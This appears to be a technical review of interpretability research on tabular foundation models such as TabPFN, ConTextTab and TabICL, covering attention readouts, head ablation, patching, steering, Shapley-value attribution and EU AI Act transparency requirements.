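Some of TabPFN's behaviour in regression resembles kernel smoothing. *TabPFN* (2025), which compares the model with Gaussian process regression, finds that TabPFN's predictions beyond the range of the data stay close to the last observed label. A Gaussian kernel smoother does the same, because far from the data the row at the nearest edge dominates the average. With only 11 training points from a rapidly varying function, TabPFN predicted a constant, as a smoother with a very wide kernel would.

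Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, examines whether such models keep improving as the context grows. He divides the error into variance, which depends on the particular rows in the sample, and bias, which remains after averaging over samples. Variance vanishes if replacing one of n rows changes the prediction by at most

L n^(−α), with α > 1/2

where L is a constant. A simple average of yes-or-no labels meets this condition, since one label can change it by at most 1/n. Bias vanishes only if the prediction becomes localised, meaning that it depends increasingly on rows close to the query. Classical smoothers achieve this by narrowing the kernel as data accumulate. Nagler argues that the transformer design behind the original TabPFN ensures that variance falls but does not ensure localisation. He reports that a simple localisation step added after training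 reduced the model's bias.

If all raw attention scores lie between −3 and 3, no row can receive more than e⁶, or about 403, times the weight of another. If 1% of the context rows are close to the query, they can then receive at most 80% of the total weight, and if only 0.1% are close, at most 29%. In a larger table, a smoother could average over a narrower neighbourhood that still contained enough rows, but this attention step could not put most of its weight there.

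An example in *Prior-Fitted Networks Scale to Larger Datasets When Treated as Weak Learners* (2025) also suggests limited localisation. On a task with six classes, TabPFN gave one row's true class a probability of 0.192, barely above chance. Replacing 100 context rows with copies of that row raised the probability to 0.992. Adding copies without removing any rows also helped, but the paper suggests that the remaining irrelevant rows limited the benefit. A narrow kernel would have almost ignored those rows. This is a single case, though, and it may be reasonable for a network not to rely on one matching row if labels are noisy.

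In TabPFN v2's classifier, layer-9 attention is fairly concentrated. Its mean entropy is 1.756, equivalent to an even split over about six rows, compared with about 23 in layer 0. Biloš and colleagues also report a mean maximum weight of 0.925, but this can't be an average over all queries and heads, because the mean entropy would then be at most about 0.8. It may be the mean of each dataset's largest weight.

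This concentration doesn't contradict Nagler's argument, which is about what happens as tables grow. On six datasets, the vote matched TabPFN v2 about equally well with 1,000 and 1,500 context rows, but that range is too narrow to show what happens in much larger tables.

### What determines similarity

Biloš and colleagues present their rules as simple descriptions of the models' behaviour that experiments could prove wrong, and caution that they are "not claims about internal computation". In the abstract, however, they make the stronger claim that the models "realize" these readouts and that causal interventions confirm them.

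The vote uses the layer-9 weights but doesn't explain how the network determines which rows are similar. Distance between rows in the raw columns explains an average of 22% of the variance in these weights, and distance between their hidden states one layer earlier explains 48%. A combination of four distance measures explains 60%. Even if the hidden states explained the weights perfectly, we would still need to explain how the earlier layers produced those states.

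In a classical smoother, the similarity of two rows depends only on those rows. In TabPFN v2 it can also depend on the rest of the context, including the labels. If rent depends strongly on area and barely on age, the network can learn from the labelled flats to treat two flats of the same size as similar even if their ages differ. Coefficients and products of columns could therefore affect which rows receive attention, even if the final step only averages labels. Either a successful vote rule or a readable product is consistent with a network that both computes such quantities and averages labels.

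The network may form a prediction before the vote. Per-layer decoders recover much of the answer from early layers, so the query row's hidden state could already represent a likely class by layer 9. Attention might then select context rows whose labels match that class, and the vote would mainly turn an existing answer into a form the decoder can use. In that case, the vote would correlate highly with the model's prediction without being its source.

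A regression table with a known formula could help show what kind of similarity the network uses to weight context rows. Suppose z = 3x + y, and the query has x = 1 and y = 1, so the correct answer is 4. One context row, with x = 1.3 and y = 1, is close to the query but has a label of 4.9. Another, with x = 0 and y = 4, is much further away but has a label of 4. A kernel based on distance between column values would give more weight to the nearby row. If late attention consistently favoured the distant row across many such pairs, the network would have to be using an estimate of the function, or of the answer itself, to weight the rows.

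## Removing attention heads and steering the model

The readout rules describe how a model combines rows, while *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* examines how TabPFN-2.5 combines columns. The regression model has 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17, each with three feature-attention heads. The study ablated each head in turn, copied head outputs between runs, and tried to steer the predictions.

It used two synthetic functions. One was z = ab + c. The other had 50 columns and added up the products of all ordered pairs, including each column with itself:

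z = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼ

The table shows each head's largest effect, with the layer where it occurred in brackets. Here σ is presumably the standard deviation of the labels, and the percentages are restoration scores.

| Head | Ablation, ab + c | Patching, ab + c | Ablation, 50 columns | Patching, 50 columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015σ (13) | 0.228σ (13) | 0.023σ (15) | 13.2% (5) |
| 1 | 0.016σ (12) | 0.196σ (12) | 0.035σ (17) | −25.5% (17) |
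| 2 | 0.076σ (0) | 0.228σ (6) | 0.074σ (16) | −18.5% (13) |

Ablating head 2 had two to five times the effect of ablating either of the other heads. The study concludes that head 2 dominates on both functions. The head's most important layer is layer 0 for the first function and layer 16 for the second, which the study tentatively attributes to the second function being more complex.

However, head 2 in layer 0 and head 2 in layer 16 have separate weights and share a number only because of their position in the list. If the numbers were unrelated to the heads' roles, the largest effects on two functions would still fall on the same number one time in three.

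The shift between layers is also less clear than the table suggests. On the 50-column function, ablating head 2 in layer 0 had an effect of 0.066σ, almost as large as the 0.074σ in layer 16. The more consistent result is that head 2 in layer 0 matters for both functions. It might serve a general purpose, such as bringing column values into the answer token, in which case the peak in layer 16 would be an additional effect on the second function.

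All these effects are small. An ablation that changed a perfect model's predictions by a root-mean-square amount of 0.076σ would lower R² by only 0.076², or about 0.006. The study used one random seed. Measuring the layer-0 effect on ab + c with 64 rows instead of 512 gave 0.078σ, so at least that peak is not specific to 512 rows.

In layer 0, heads 0 and 2 both concentrated their attention, yet ablating head 0 had almost no effect, which adds to the doubts about attention as an explanation. Head 0's entropy was equivalent to an even split over about 1.4 of a row's four positions for ab + c, and over 2.2 of 35 for the 50-column function.

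### Redundancy and repair

The small ablation effects could also reflect redundancy or repair by later layers. *Do tabular foundation models repair themselves*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes the two by measuring two effects of removing a layer. The total effect is the change in the output when later layers react normally. The direct effect is the change when the researcher holds later layers at their original values. If a layer adds 50 to a predicted rent and later layers make up the missing 50 after its removal, the direct effect is 50 and the total effect is 0, which indicates repair. If both effects are near 0, the post calls the layer redundant.

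The post tested whole layers of four models on 15 binary classification datasets. It classed 78% of the dataset-layer pairs as redundant in TabFM, Google's tabular foundation model, 44% in Mitra, 41% in TabICL and 16% in a small LimiX model. It classed at most 11% as repair in any model. Balef and colleagues had argued for self-repair because models recovered after layers were skipped. The post's results weaken that argument, because their method measured only total effects. The post did not test TabPFN or individual heads, so the small effects in TabPFN-2.5 could come from either redundancy or repair.

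### Is the second function harder?

The 50-column function has 2,500 terms, but it equals the square of one sum:

Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₅₀)²

A network that has learned this rule needs one addition and one squaring, so by that count the function is no harder than ab + c, which needs one multiplication and one addition. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* gives the identity and uses it to explain why copying any single group of columns had little effect.

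The hard part may be finding the rule. A general quadratic formula in 50 columns has 1,326 coefficients, while the study's default settings leave 500 labelled rows. TabPFN-2.5 might therefore predict this function poorly, and the study does not report its accuracy. If the predictions are poor, the layer with the largest ablation effect is weak evidence of where the model computes the square.

When the formula changed, the number of columns also rose from 3 to 50, and the number of vectors per row rose from 4 to 35. These factors could be separated with two more tables, one with 50 columns and the label x₁x₂ + x₃, and one with three columns and the label (a + b + c)². If the late peak appeared in the first table but not the second, the number of columns would be a better explanation than the formula.

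### Why a patch can have a negative score

A restoration score is negative when copying a clean output into the corrupted run moves the prediction further from its clean value. The study suggests that this happens because the two runs have diverged by the later layers, so a clean output disrupts the corrupted calculation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, likewise notes that a clean value may be incompatible with a corrupted context.

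Squaring alone can produce a negative score for a single row. Suppose two heads each carry half of the sum. In the clean run both halves are −2, so the answer is (−4)² = 16. Corruption adds 3 to each half, which gives 2² = 4. Copying one clean half into the corrupted run gives (−2 + 1)² = 1, which is further from the clean answer. The score is (1 − 4)/(16 − 4), or −25%, even though the copied head carried correct information.

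This cannot explain the study's negative scores if they compare average predictions. The corruption added 3 to each of ten columns, which raised the sum by 30 and the correct answer by 900 on average. If copying a head removed a share f of the shift in the sum, the average score would be 1 − (1 − f)², which is positive for any f between 0 and 1.

But TabPFN's predictions did not follow the function on these rows. The average gap between the clean and corrupted predictions was 1.81. Even if that figure is in standard deviations of the label, the correct gap would have been 12.7. If the study corrupted only query rows, those rows' sums were typically more than four standard deviations above the context average, so the scores may reflect how the model handles very unfamiliar rows.

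A second kind of corruption replaced columns with random values. Its positive and negative effects cancelled, leaving an average gap of about 0.05. The resulting percentages changed with the random seed, so the study discarded them.

### Copying a whole layer

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* also replaced the entire hidden state after each layer with its clean version. This restored about 100% of the prediction at every layer, which the paper describes as consistent with a highly distributed representation.

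The result follows from the procedure. Once every vector after layer 5 has its clean value, layer 6 and all later layers receive exactly the same input as in the clean run. The prediction must therefore match the clean run's, regardless of how the network stores information.

Biloš and colleagues report the same outcome for TabPFN v2 and explain why it occurs. On a dataset of used-car prices, shuffling the context labels lowered R² from 0.867 to −0.048, and copying in the clean hidden states restored it to exactly 0.867. This confirms that the patching code works, but finding where the model performs a calculation requires a patch that leaves some positions corrupted.

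A narrower test in the TabPFN-2.5 study copied one position at a time. With a single query row, only the last position mattered, and copying it restored the whole prediction. With 64 query rows, no position had much effect, and the study concluded that the calculation could not be localised by position. But the sequence had 264 positions plus one for each query row, so these positions were probably rows. Query rows do not attend to each other, so copying one of 64 would change only one prediction and move the average by about a sixty-fourth of the full effect.

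### A steering test that could not succeed

The study also tried to steer TabPFN-2.5 on ab + c, using the direction described earlier, which separates ordinary rows from the same rows with b set to zero. It calculated this direction at layer 0 from 512 rows, chose a steering strength from 0 to 10 using 256 other rows, and measured the result on a further 256.

The direction improved the squared error by 0.0%, and the restoration score was −0.8%. Random and shuffled directions had equally little effect. Versions of the direction from two sets of rows had a cosine similarity of 0.71, so it was not just noise. But averaging had made it about 300 times smaller than the differences in individual rows, because positive and negative values of b largely cancel.

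*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* attributes the failure to in-context learning. In many language models, a few attention heads summarise the examples in a prompt as a vector, and inserting that vector into another prompt can make the model perform the same task. The study argues that TabPFN has no fixed task direction to insert, because it works out the task afresh from each context through attention.

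The choice of test is a simpler explanation. Suppose, as the setup implies, that the study added the direction to rows with b = 0 and compared the predictions with ab + c. Those rows no longer contain the original values of b, which differ from row to row, and a fixed vector cannot put them back. Even if TabPFN encoded b perfectly, steering could only raise b by the same amount k in every row. The prediction would become ak + c, with an expected squared error of

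E[(ab + c − ak − c)²] = E[a²] × E[(b − k)²] = 1 + k²

This is lowest when k = 0 (no steering), so 0.0% is the largest improvement such a direction could give.

If the study set b to zero only in the query rows, it changed the value of one column but not the task, so its result does not show whether TabPFN has a task direction. A fairer first test would keep a above zero and compare rows where b is 3 with rows where b is 1. Adding the difference in activations to new rows with b = 1 should raise the prediction by 2 when a is 1 and by 4 when a is 2. Testing for a task direction would require changing the function that generates the labels.

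### Models that do respond to steering

A similar method worked on time series. Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, steered MOMENT and Chronos, two models trained on large collections of series. They generated many wave-shaped series and many without waves, and took the median hidden states of each group at every layer and position. The steering matrix S was the difference between the two medians:

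hᵢ ← hᵢ + λSᵢ

where i is the layer and λ is the strength. When the models received a flat series, steering made the output periodic. A different matrix produced a rising trend, and a mixture of the two produced both. Wiliński and colleagues also turned normal heartbeats into ones that resembled abnormal heartbeats. The method needed some tuning, with λ at about 0.1 for Chronos and 1 for MOMENT. Using means instead of medians made no noticeable difference, but steering a single position was not enough.

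That last result suggests one reason for the failure in TabPFN-2.5, where the appendix describes an intervention at only one layer. The choice of concept probably matters more. Adding a wave requires a similar change in every series, whereas restoring ab requires a different change in each row. Time also means the same thing in every series, so a trend can keep one direction in the hidden states, but table columns have no fixed meaning. The comparison with time series cannot show which of these differences explains the TabPFN result.

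Small transformers are a closer comparison because some learn regression only from examples in their context and still form task vectors. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, a three-layer transformer formed them when inputs and labels directly followed one another, but not when an extra marker separated them. The vectors became less distinct in deeper networks, possibly because the task information spread over several layers. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) trained a small transformer on regressions that each used one of several hidden sets of inputs. During training, the hidden states for different sets separated as the model moved from a general method using 16 inputs towards the best method using 4.

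A network that learns from context can therefore still form a task direction. But TabPFN may lack a shared direction because its training is more varied, which would be consistent with the failure to read coefficients across fits.

Newer tabular models do respond to a more flexible kind of edit. Zeldes (2026), in *Closing the Context Gap*, gave TabPFN-3 and TabFM only part of a dataset's labelled rows and corrected their final hidden states to resemble those from the full context. The correction was

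ĥ = h + Wh + b

where h is the hidden state of a query row and W and b are fitted separately for each dataset. The fit used 1,000 synthetic rows without labels. Across 38 classification datasets, the correction worked well on real test rows. With 10% of the context, it recovered a median of 48.3% of the lost performance in TabPFN-3 and 44.7% in TabFM. Five datasets showed no average benefit in either model.

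Zeldes concludes that the hidden states are "readily steerable". The results are good evidence that an edit fitted on some rows can help on others in the same table, but weaker evidence for a task direction, because the correction changes with each hidden state and W and b are fitted separately for each dataset. The correction also acts just before the decoder, where an edit can adjust the prediction without changing the computation that led to it. Using a different kind of intervention, Li and colleagues found no average gain from one form of causal attention steering at a fixed strength.

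### Finding a boundary in ConTextTab

ConTextTab is a tabular foundation model from the software company SAP. Spinaci, Polewczyk and colleagues (*ConTextTab*, 2025) trained it on about two million real tables and gave it the column names as well as the values. Its 12 layers alternate between feature attention and sample attention. Each cell keeps its own vector of 768 numbers, so a researcher can follow a column through the network more easily than in TabPFN-2.5, which groups columns in threes.

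Aßmann, in *Row-Attention Extracts, Column-Attention Projects*, a study for a 2026 workshop, tested ConTextTab on tables with two columns and a straight boundary between two classes. The boundary's angle changes from table to table. If n is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the boundary and t is a threshold, the class depends on the sign of

x · n − t

For example, let n = (0.87, 0.50) and t = 0.4. A query at (1, −0.5) has a value of 0.87 − 0.25 − 0.4 = 0.22, which puts it in the positive class. If the boundary turns by 90 degrees, so that n = (−0.50, 0.87), the value becomes −1.33 and the class changes. To answer correctly, the model has to learn the boundary from the labelled rows and apply it to the query.

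Aßmann used activation patching to find where these steps occur. ConTextTab makes this difficult because it normalises the hidden state after each step, so a change in one step's output also rescales everything else. Aßmann therefore patched only at the boundaries between sub-blocks, the units that make up each layer. As in TabPFN-2.5, these patches are informative only if they leave some positions unchanged.

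Aßmann reports that sample attention in layer 0 extracts n and t from the labelled rows. This work is spread over all 12 heads, and each one is necessary. Feature attention then gradually combines the query's two values with the boundary. The last three layers account for 0.588 of the causal weight, compared with 0.25 if all 12 layers contributed equally.

One attention step could plausibly find the angle. If the columns are independent standard normal variables and the labels are +1 and −1, multiplying each row's position by its label and averaging over rows gives a vector that points along n. Sample attention can calculate this average once each cell's vector contains both the value and the label. The late role of feature attention resembles what Zhao and colleagues found in TabPFN v2, where weakening feature attention in the last layer changed the slopes of relevant columns.

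The layers may play these different roles without having specialised weights. By default, ConTextTab uses the same weights in all 12 layers, which reduces its trainable parameters from 172 million to 16 million. If Aßmann studied this version, the other 11 layers reuse the weights of the sample attention that extracts the boundary in layer 0. The layers' roles would then differ only because their inputs differ.

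Aßmann's formula uses a single estimate of the boundary, whereas the ideal Bayesian predictor averages over every boundary that fits the labelled rows. Suppose two queries are the same distance from the estimated boundary, but one is near the labelled rows and the other is far along the boundary. The formula gives both the same confidence, while the Bayesian predictor gives the distant one lower confidence because a small error in the boundary's angle moves the boundary further there. Comparing ConTextTab's confidence on such pairs would show whether the formula or the Bayesian predictor describes it better.

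ConTextTab would also suit a fairer steering test. If it stores the boundary's angle the same way in every table, a researcher could average its hidden states over many tables with n at 30 degrees, do the same for tables with n at 60 degrees, and add the difference to its hidden states for a new table. The predicted boundary should then turn by about 30 degrees. Since ConTextTab also learns each task from its context, this result would count against the claim that models of this kind have no task direction to insert.

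## Does internal structure make these models transparent?

Gupta and colleagues write that their findings bring the models closer to being "more transparent and trustworthy". Knauer and Rodner suggest that understanding neurons can "foster trust among users", especially in hospitals. Neither paper spells out the argument, but it seems to have three steps:

1. Researchers can decode meaningful quantities, such as slopes or diagnoses, from a model's hidden states.
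2. These quantities show how the model reaches its decisions.
3. People who know how a model reaches its decisions can check them and judge when to trust them.

### From a decoded quantity to a trusted decision

A quantity that can be decoded from a model may not affect its prediction, as Darade and Thorat found for the quotient stored in their small transformers. Patching and steering could test this in TabPFN, but Gupta and colleagues leave both to future work.

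Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only simple arithmetic, which is far from the noisy relationships in real data. They wrote the formula themselves and knew which product to look for, whereas nobody has a formula for loan defaults or hospital deaths. Knauer and Rodner did use hospital records, but the diagnosis groups they highlighted did not reappear among the best pairs in their follow-up study.

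Even if all these problems were solved and a bank knew that its model multiplies debt by interest rate in layer 6, the bank could not tell a rejected applicant from this alone which of her details counted against her or what would have changed the outcome. The model would do the same multiplication for accepted applicants. A reader commenting on the blog Mindful Modeler similarly expects research on internal mechanisms to reveal more about how these models work than about which factors mattered for one prediction.

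The claim about trust also needs evidence from users. An explanation helps a doctor only if it makes her better at telling good predictions from bad ones. An explanation that merely sounds medical could make her trust the bad ones too. Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Knauer and Rodner tested this.

### What internal findings are good for

Biloš and colleagues defend their work on more practical grounds, arguing that a description of how a model predicts can show where it will fail and which component to fix. The attacks based on their readout rules support this only weakly, because they often harmed ordinary classifiers too, but the experiments on column order are more convincing.

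Balance Scale is a small public dataset about which way a scale tips. With a weight of 1 at distance 2 on the left and a weight of 3 at distance 4 on the right, the scale tips right, because 3 × 4 is more than 1 × 2. Swapping the two sides makes it tip left, but the row still contains the same four numbers. All four columns also have the same distribution. A network that compresses each row without tracking which column each number came from will therefore give both rows the same vector, so it cannot classify both correctly.

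Biloš and colleagues identified the components that prevent this. When they removed the position signal from the first version of TabICL, its accuracy on Balance Scale fell by 44 percentage points. TabICLv2 has a second safeguard, and removing the position signal alone hardly affected it. With both safeguards removed, its accuracy on a harder 12-column version of the dataset fell by 50 points, to the level of always guessing the most common class.

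They also found that reordering a table's columns could change accuracy by up to 8 points. An applicant's result shouldn't depend on how a bank orders its columns. Setting TabPFN v2's column-specific weights to zero, the edit that left its benchmark accuracy unchanged, removed part of this dependence. The model's predictions then stayed exactly the same when columns swapped places within a pair or whole pairs moved, but regrouping the columns into different pairs could still change the predictions.

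These benefits of looking inside a model concern parts of the architecture that work the same way for every table. None of them came from decoding a slope or a concept.

Internal access could also help test other explanations. If an attribution method attributes most of a prediction to floor area, blocking the answer token from reading the floor area's vector should change that prediction substantially. Zhao and colleagues weakened this kind of connection in TabPFN v2, so the experiment is feasible, but no one appears to have used it to check an attribution tool.

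### An account of one fit may expire with the context

An audit of a conventional model remains valid until someone retrains it. In a tabular foundation model, the predictor is the weights plus the context. Mindful Modeler's *Context is the new training* points out that users can edit the context instead of retraining.

Suppose that defaults in the bank's context rise with debt and barely vary with age. An audit might correctly find that age has little influence. If the bank then adds last month's loans, which include many young borrowers who defaulted, the same weights could produce predictions that depend heavily on age, and the audit would be out of date.

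Researchers therefore need to recheck a claim about a fit whenever the context changes. To avoid this, they would have to show how the weights turn a range of contexts into predictors, which is much harder than decoding one slope.

### What Shapley values answer

Post-hoc attribution avoids the hidden states and works only with inputs and predictions. Its best-known form uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players. The players here are the columns, and the payout is the gap between one prediction and a baseline, usually the average prediction. With M columns, the Shapley value of column j is

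φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set of columns S that excludes j, and v(S) is the prediction when the model knows only the columns in S. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, list the four conditions that lead to this formula. The values must add up to the gap. Columns that always contribute equally get equal credit, and columns that never change anything get none. When games combine in a weighted sum, their Shapley values must combine in the same way.

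These conditions leave open what it means to know only some of the columns. Suppose a table gives each flat's area in both square metres and square feet. Rent is 15 per square metre, the average flat has 60 m², and the model predicts 1,050 for a flat of 70 m², which is 150 above average. Suppose also that this particular fit uses only the square-metre column.

| Treatment of the unknown columns | Credit for m² | Credit for ft² |
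|---|---|---|
| Keep the fit, insert values from random flats | 150 | 0 |
| Keep the fit, insert values consistent with the known columns | 75 | 75 |
| Delete the columns and refit | 75 | 75 |

All three rows are correct, but they measure different things. Inserting random values shows which columns the fitted model uses, though it also creates impossible flats whose two area values don't match. The other treatments show what information the columns carry, and they assign importance to a column that the model ignores.

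Refitting a tabular foundation model after deleting columns takes unusually little computation, because it requires only another pass. Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024) used such refitting to calculate Shapley values for the first TabPFN in *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN*. They compared this method with KernelSHAP, a common approximation that inserts random values, on three datasets with six columns each. For the same amount of computation, refitting almost always came closer to the exact Shapley values. However, the exact values were presumably those defined by refitting, so KernelSHAP was partly at a disadvantage because it estimates a different quantity.

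shapiq's *Explaining TabPFN*, a tutorial for a software package, applies the refitting method to TabPFN v2 with 30 context rows of Californian housing data. For one district, the model predicts a house value of 0.859 (in units of $100,000), against an average prediction of 2.086. The eight Shapley values add up to exactly this gap. The largest, −0.519, belongs to the sixth column, which is average household size in the dataset's usual order. Median income follows with −0.255. The program had a budget of 50 of the 256 possible subsets, so the individual values are estimates even though their total is exact. When it also assigns credit to pairs of columns, household size gets −0.690 on its own and another +0.327 jointly with income.

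A Shapley value of −0.519 doesn't mean that household size lowers house prices, or that a district with average household size would get a prediction 0.519 higher. Shapley values also don't show how the network made its prediction, because two networks that always make the same predictions have identical Shapley values even if they compute those predictions differently. Researchers could tell these networks apart by studying their hidden states, although an applicant may not care about the difference. A counterfactual search, which looks for small changes that reverse a decision, is a more direct way for her to find out what she would have to change. Rundel and colleagues include such a search in their software.

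shapiq describes refitting as faithful to the model. Mindful Modeler's *The interpretability tax on tabular foundation models* instead describes an importance measure based on refitting as true to the data, and one that keeps the fit as true to the model. The disagreement arises from what "the model" means. Refitting keeps the weights but changes the context, so a full calculation with eight columns compares up to 256 predictors, only one of which made the decision.

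### Current tools and their costs

Prior Labs supports shapiq in its interpretability extension, and the extension's example notebook explains predictions for individual patients with suspected coronary disease. According to another comment on Mindful Modeler, TabICL's code for computing Shapley values relies on the model's ability to handle missing data. This is another definition of not knowing a column, so the two tools may give different scores even when the predictions agree.

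Explanations that need many predictions are slow because tabular foundation models do most of their computation at prediction time. Mindful Modeler tested permutation importance, which shuffles one column at a time and measures how much accuracy drops. This took 104 seconds on a laptop for TabICL with 700 context rows and 300 test rows. With TabICL, leave-one-covariate-out importance, which removes a column and refits, took about as long as permutation importance, whereas with a random forest it took ten times as long.

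Attribution can also cover the labelled rows in the context, which are part of the predictor but are treated as given when columns are scored. Rundel and colleagues estimated how much each of 3,072 labelled rows helped the first TabPFN, then kept the best 512. On three datasets, ROC-AUC was 0.57% to 3.3% higher than with random selections of the same size. The procedure needed nearly 10,000 passes through the model.

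Other tools use tabular foundation models to explain different models. Olsen and Christensen use TabPFN to estimate the version of Shapley values that fills in missing features with values consistent with the known ones, and it was the most accurate method in most of their tests. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates feature importance without access to the model it explains. Even if its scores usually match those of other methods, it is poorly suited to detecting when a particular model relies on a column it shouldn't.

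### Interpretable by design

Cynthia Rudin argues against explaining opaque models after the fact when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she reasons that a separate explanation must be wrong for some inputs, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also disputes the claim that interpretable models have to be less accurate, particularly on tables whose columns are already meaningful.

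*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026) reports a benchmark in which TabPFN v2 averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.872, compared with 0.714 for a decision tree. A single tree is a weak representative of interpretable models, however. On a dataset of finished tic-tac-toe games, TabPFN v2 scored only 0.827 at telling whether the first player had won, while eight readable rules, one for each winning line, would classify every game correctly. Hospitals and banks rarely have such rules, and some loss of interpretability may be worth it if the model catches more emergencies.

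Rudin's argument about wrong explanations is strongest against simple stand-ins for a model, such as a vote that matches most of its predictions. Shapley values are not meant to reproduce the model's predictions on other inputs, but they can still mislead a reader who misunderstands what they measure.

Another reply is to build a simple final step into the foundation model itself. Sena and Azevedo's ShapPFN calculates a baseline and one contribution per column, then adds them up. During training, a penalty pushes these contributions towards Shapley values. On 14 datasets with few columns, the contributions matched KernelSHAP's with an average R² of 0.963 and took 0.06 seconds to compute, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP. ShapPFN's average ROC-AUC was 0.848, the same as a comparable nanoTabPFN's.

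Without the penalty, R² fell to 0.179, even though the prediction was still an exact sum with one term per column. A term labelled "income" can depend on every other column, because attention has already mixed the columns. A transparent formula in the last step therefore doesn't guarantee that each term means what its label suggests.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) introduces KernelICL, which replaces TabICL's decoder with a kernel smoother. Each prediction is a weighted average of the context labels, and the smoother computes the weights by comparing hidden states instead of raw columns.

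In the original model, identical rows get different hidden states depending on whether they are context or query rows. KernelICL therefore processes the context rows a second time as queries, so that distances between rows are meaningful. An earlier paper, *In-Context Learning of Soft Nearest Neighbor Classifiers for Intelligible Tabular Machine Learning* (Koshil, Feurer and Eggensperger, 2025), also describes a network trained to predict like a nearest-neighbour method. Both papers report no real loss of performance.

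Unlike the attention-weighted vote that Biloš and colleagues found in TabPFN v2, this average is exactly how KernelICL predicts. Miftachov and colleagues measure how easy it is to inspect by the perplexity of the weights, which is roughly the number of rows that determine the prediction. Weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 have a perplexity of 2.8, and a loan officer could read all three borrowers' records. Reading them would be impractical with a perplexity of 500. In either case, the officer couldn't see why the network considers those borrowers similar, and might not be allowed to show their records to the applicant. A later version of the paper, *Inspectable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Learning*, replaces "interpretable" in the title with "inspectable" and claims only "prediction-layer inspectability", which is more accurate.

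### What the EU AI Act requires

Under the EU's AI Act, most systems that score people's creditworthiness or triage emergency patients are high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe the system's purpose, accuracy and known limitations, and any capabilities that help explain its output.

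Article 86 lets people affected by certain decisions ask the organisation responsible for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions based on most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law, such as many medical devices. Article 86 is outside the chapter containing these duties and originally applied from 2 August 2026, so its practical effect before December 2027 is less clear.

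Neither article requires information about neurons, probes or other internal features. A bank could explain a refusal by naming the details that mattered most and saying whether a loan officer reviewed the result. It would still need to check that its attribution method identifies those details correctly. Findings about a model's internals fit better in a provider's account of the model's limitations, such as a known weakness on tables like Balance Scale.

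### Matching the claim to the evidence

Calling a model "transparent" can mean several things, and each claim needs its own test. The earlier checklist for probes and interventions covers claims that a model contains or uses a quantity, but a claim about real decisions also needs results on real tabular data. The table below covers other claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This column lowered the applicant's score | An attribution with a stated definition of "unknown", stable across repeated runs and confirmed by changing the input |
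| These past cases determined the prediction | Removing or relabelling them changes it, while doing the same to other cases does not |
| The model will fail on this kind of table | A prediction made before the test, with ordinary classifiers for comparison |
| The explanation helps people judge decisions | Users who see it catch more of the model's errors without rejecting more of its correct predictions |
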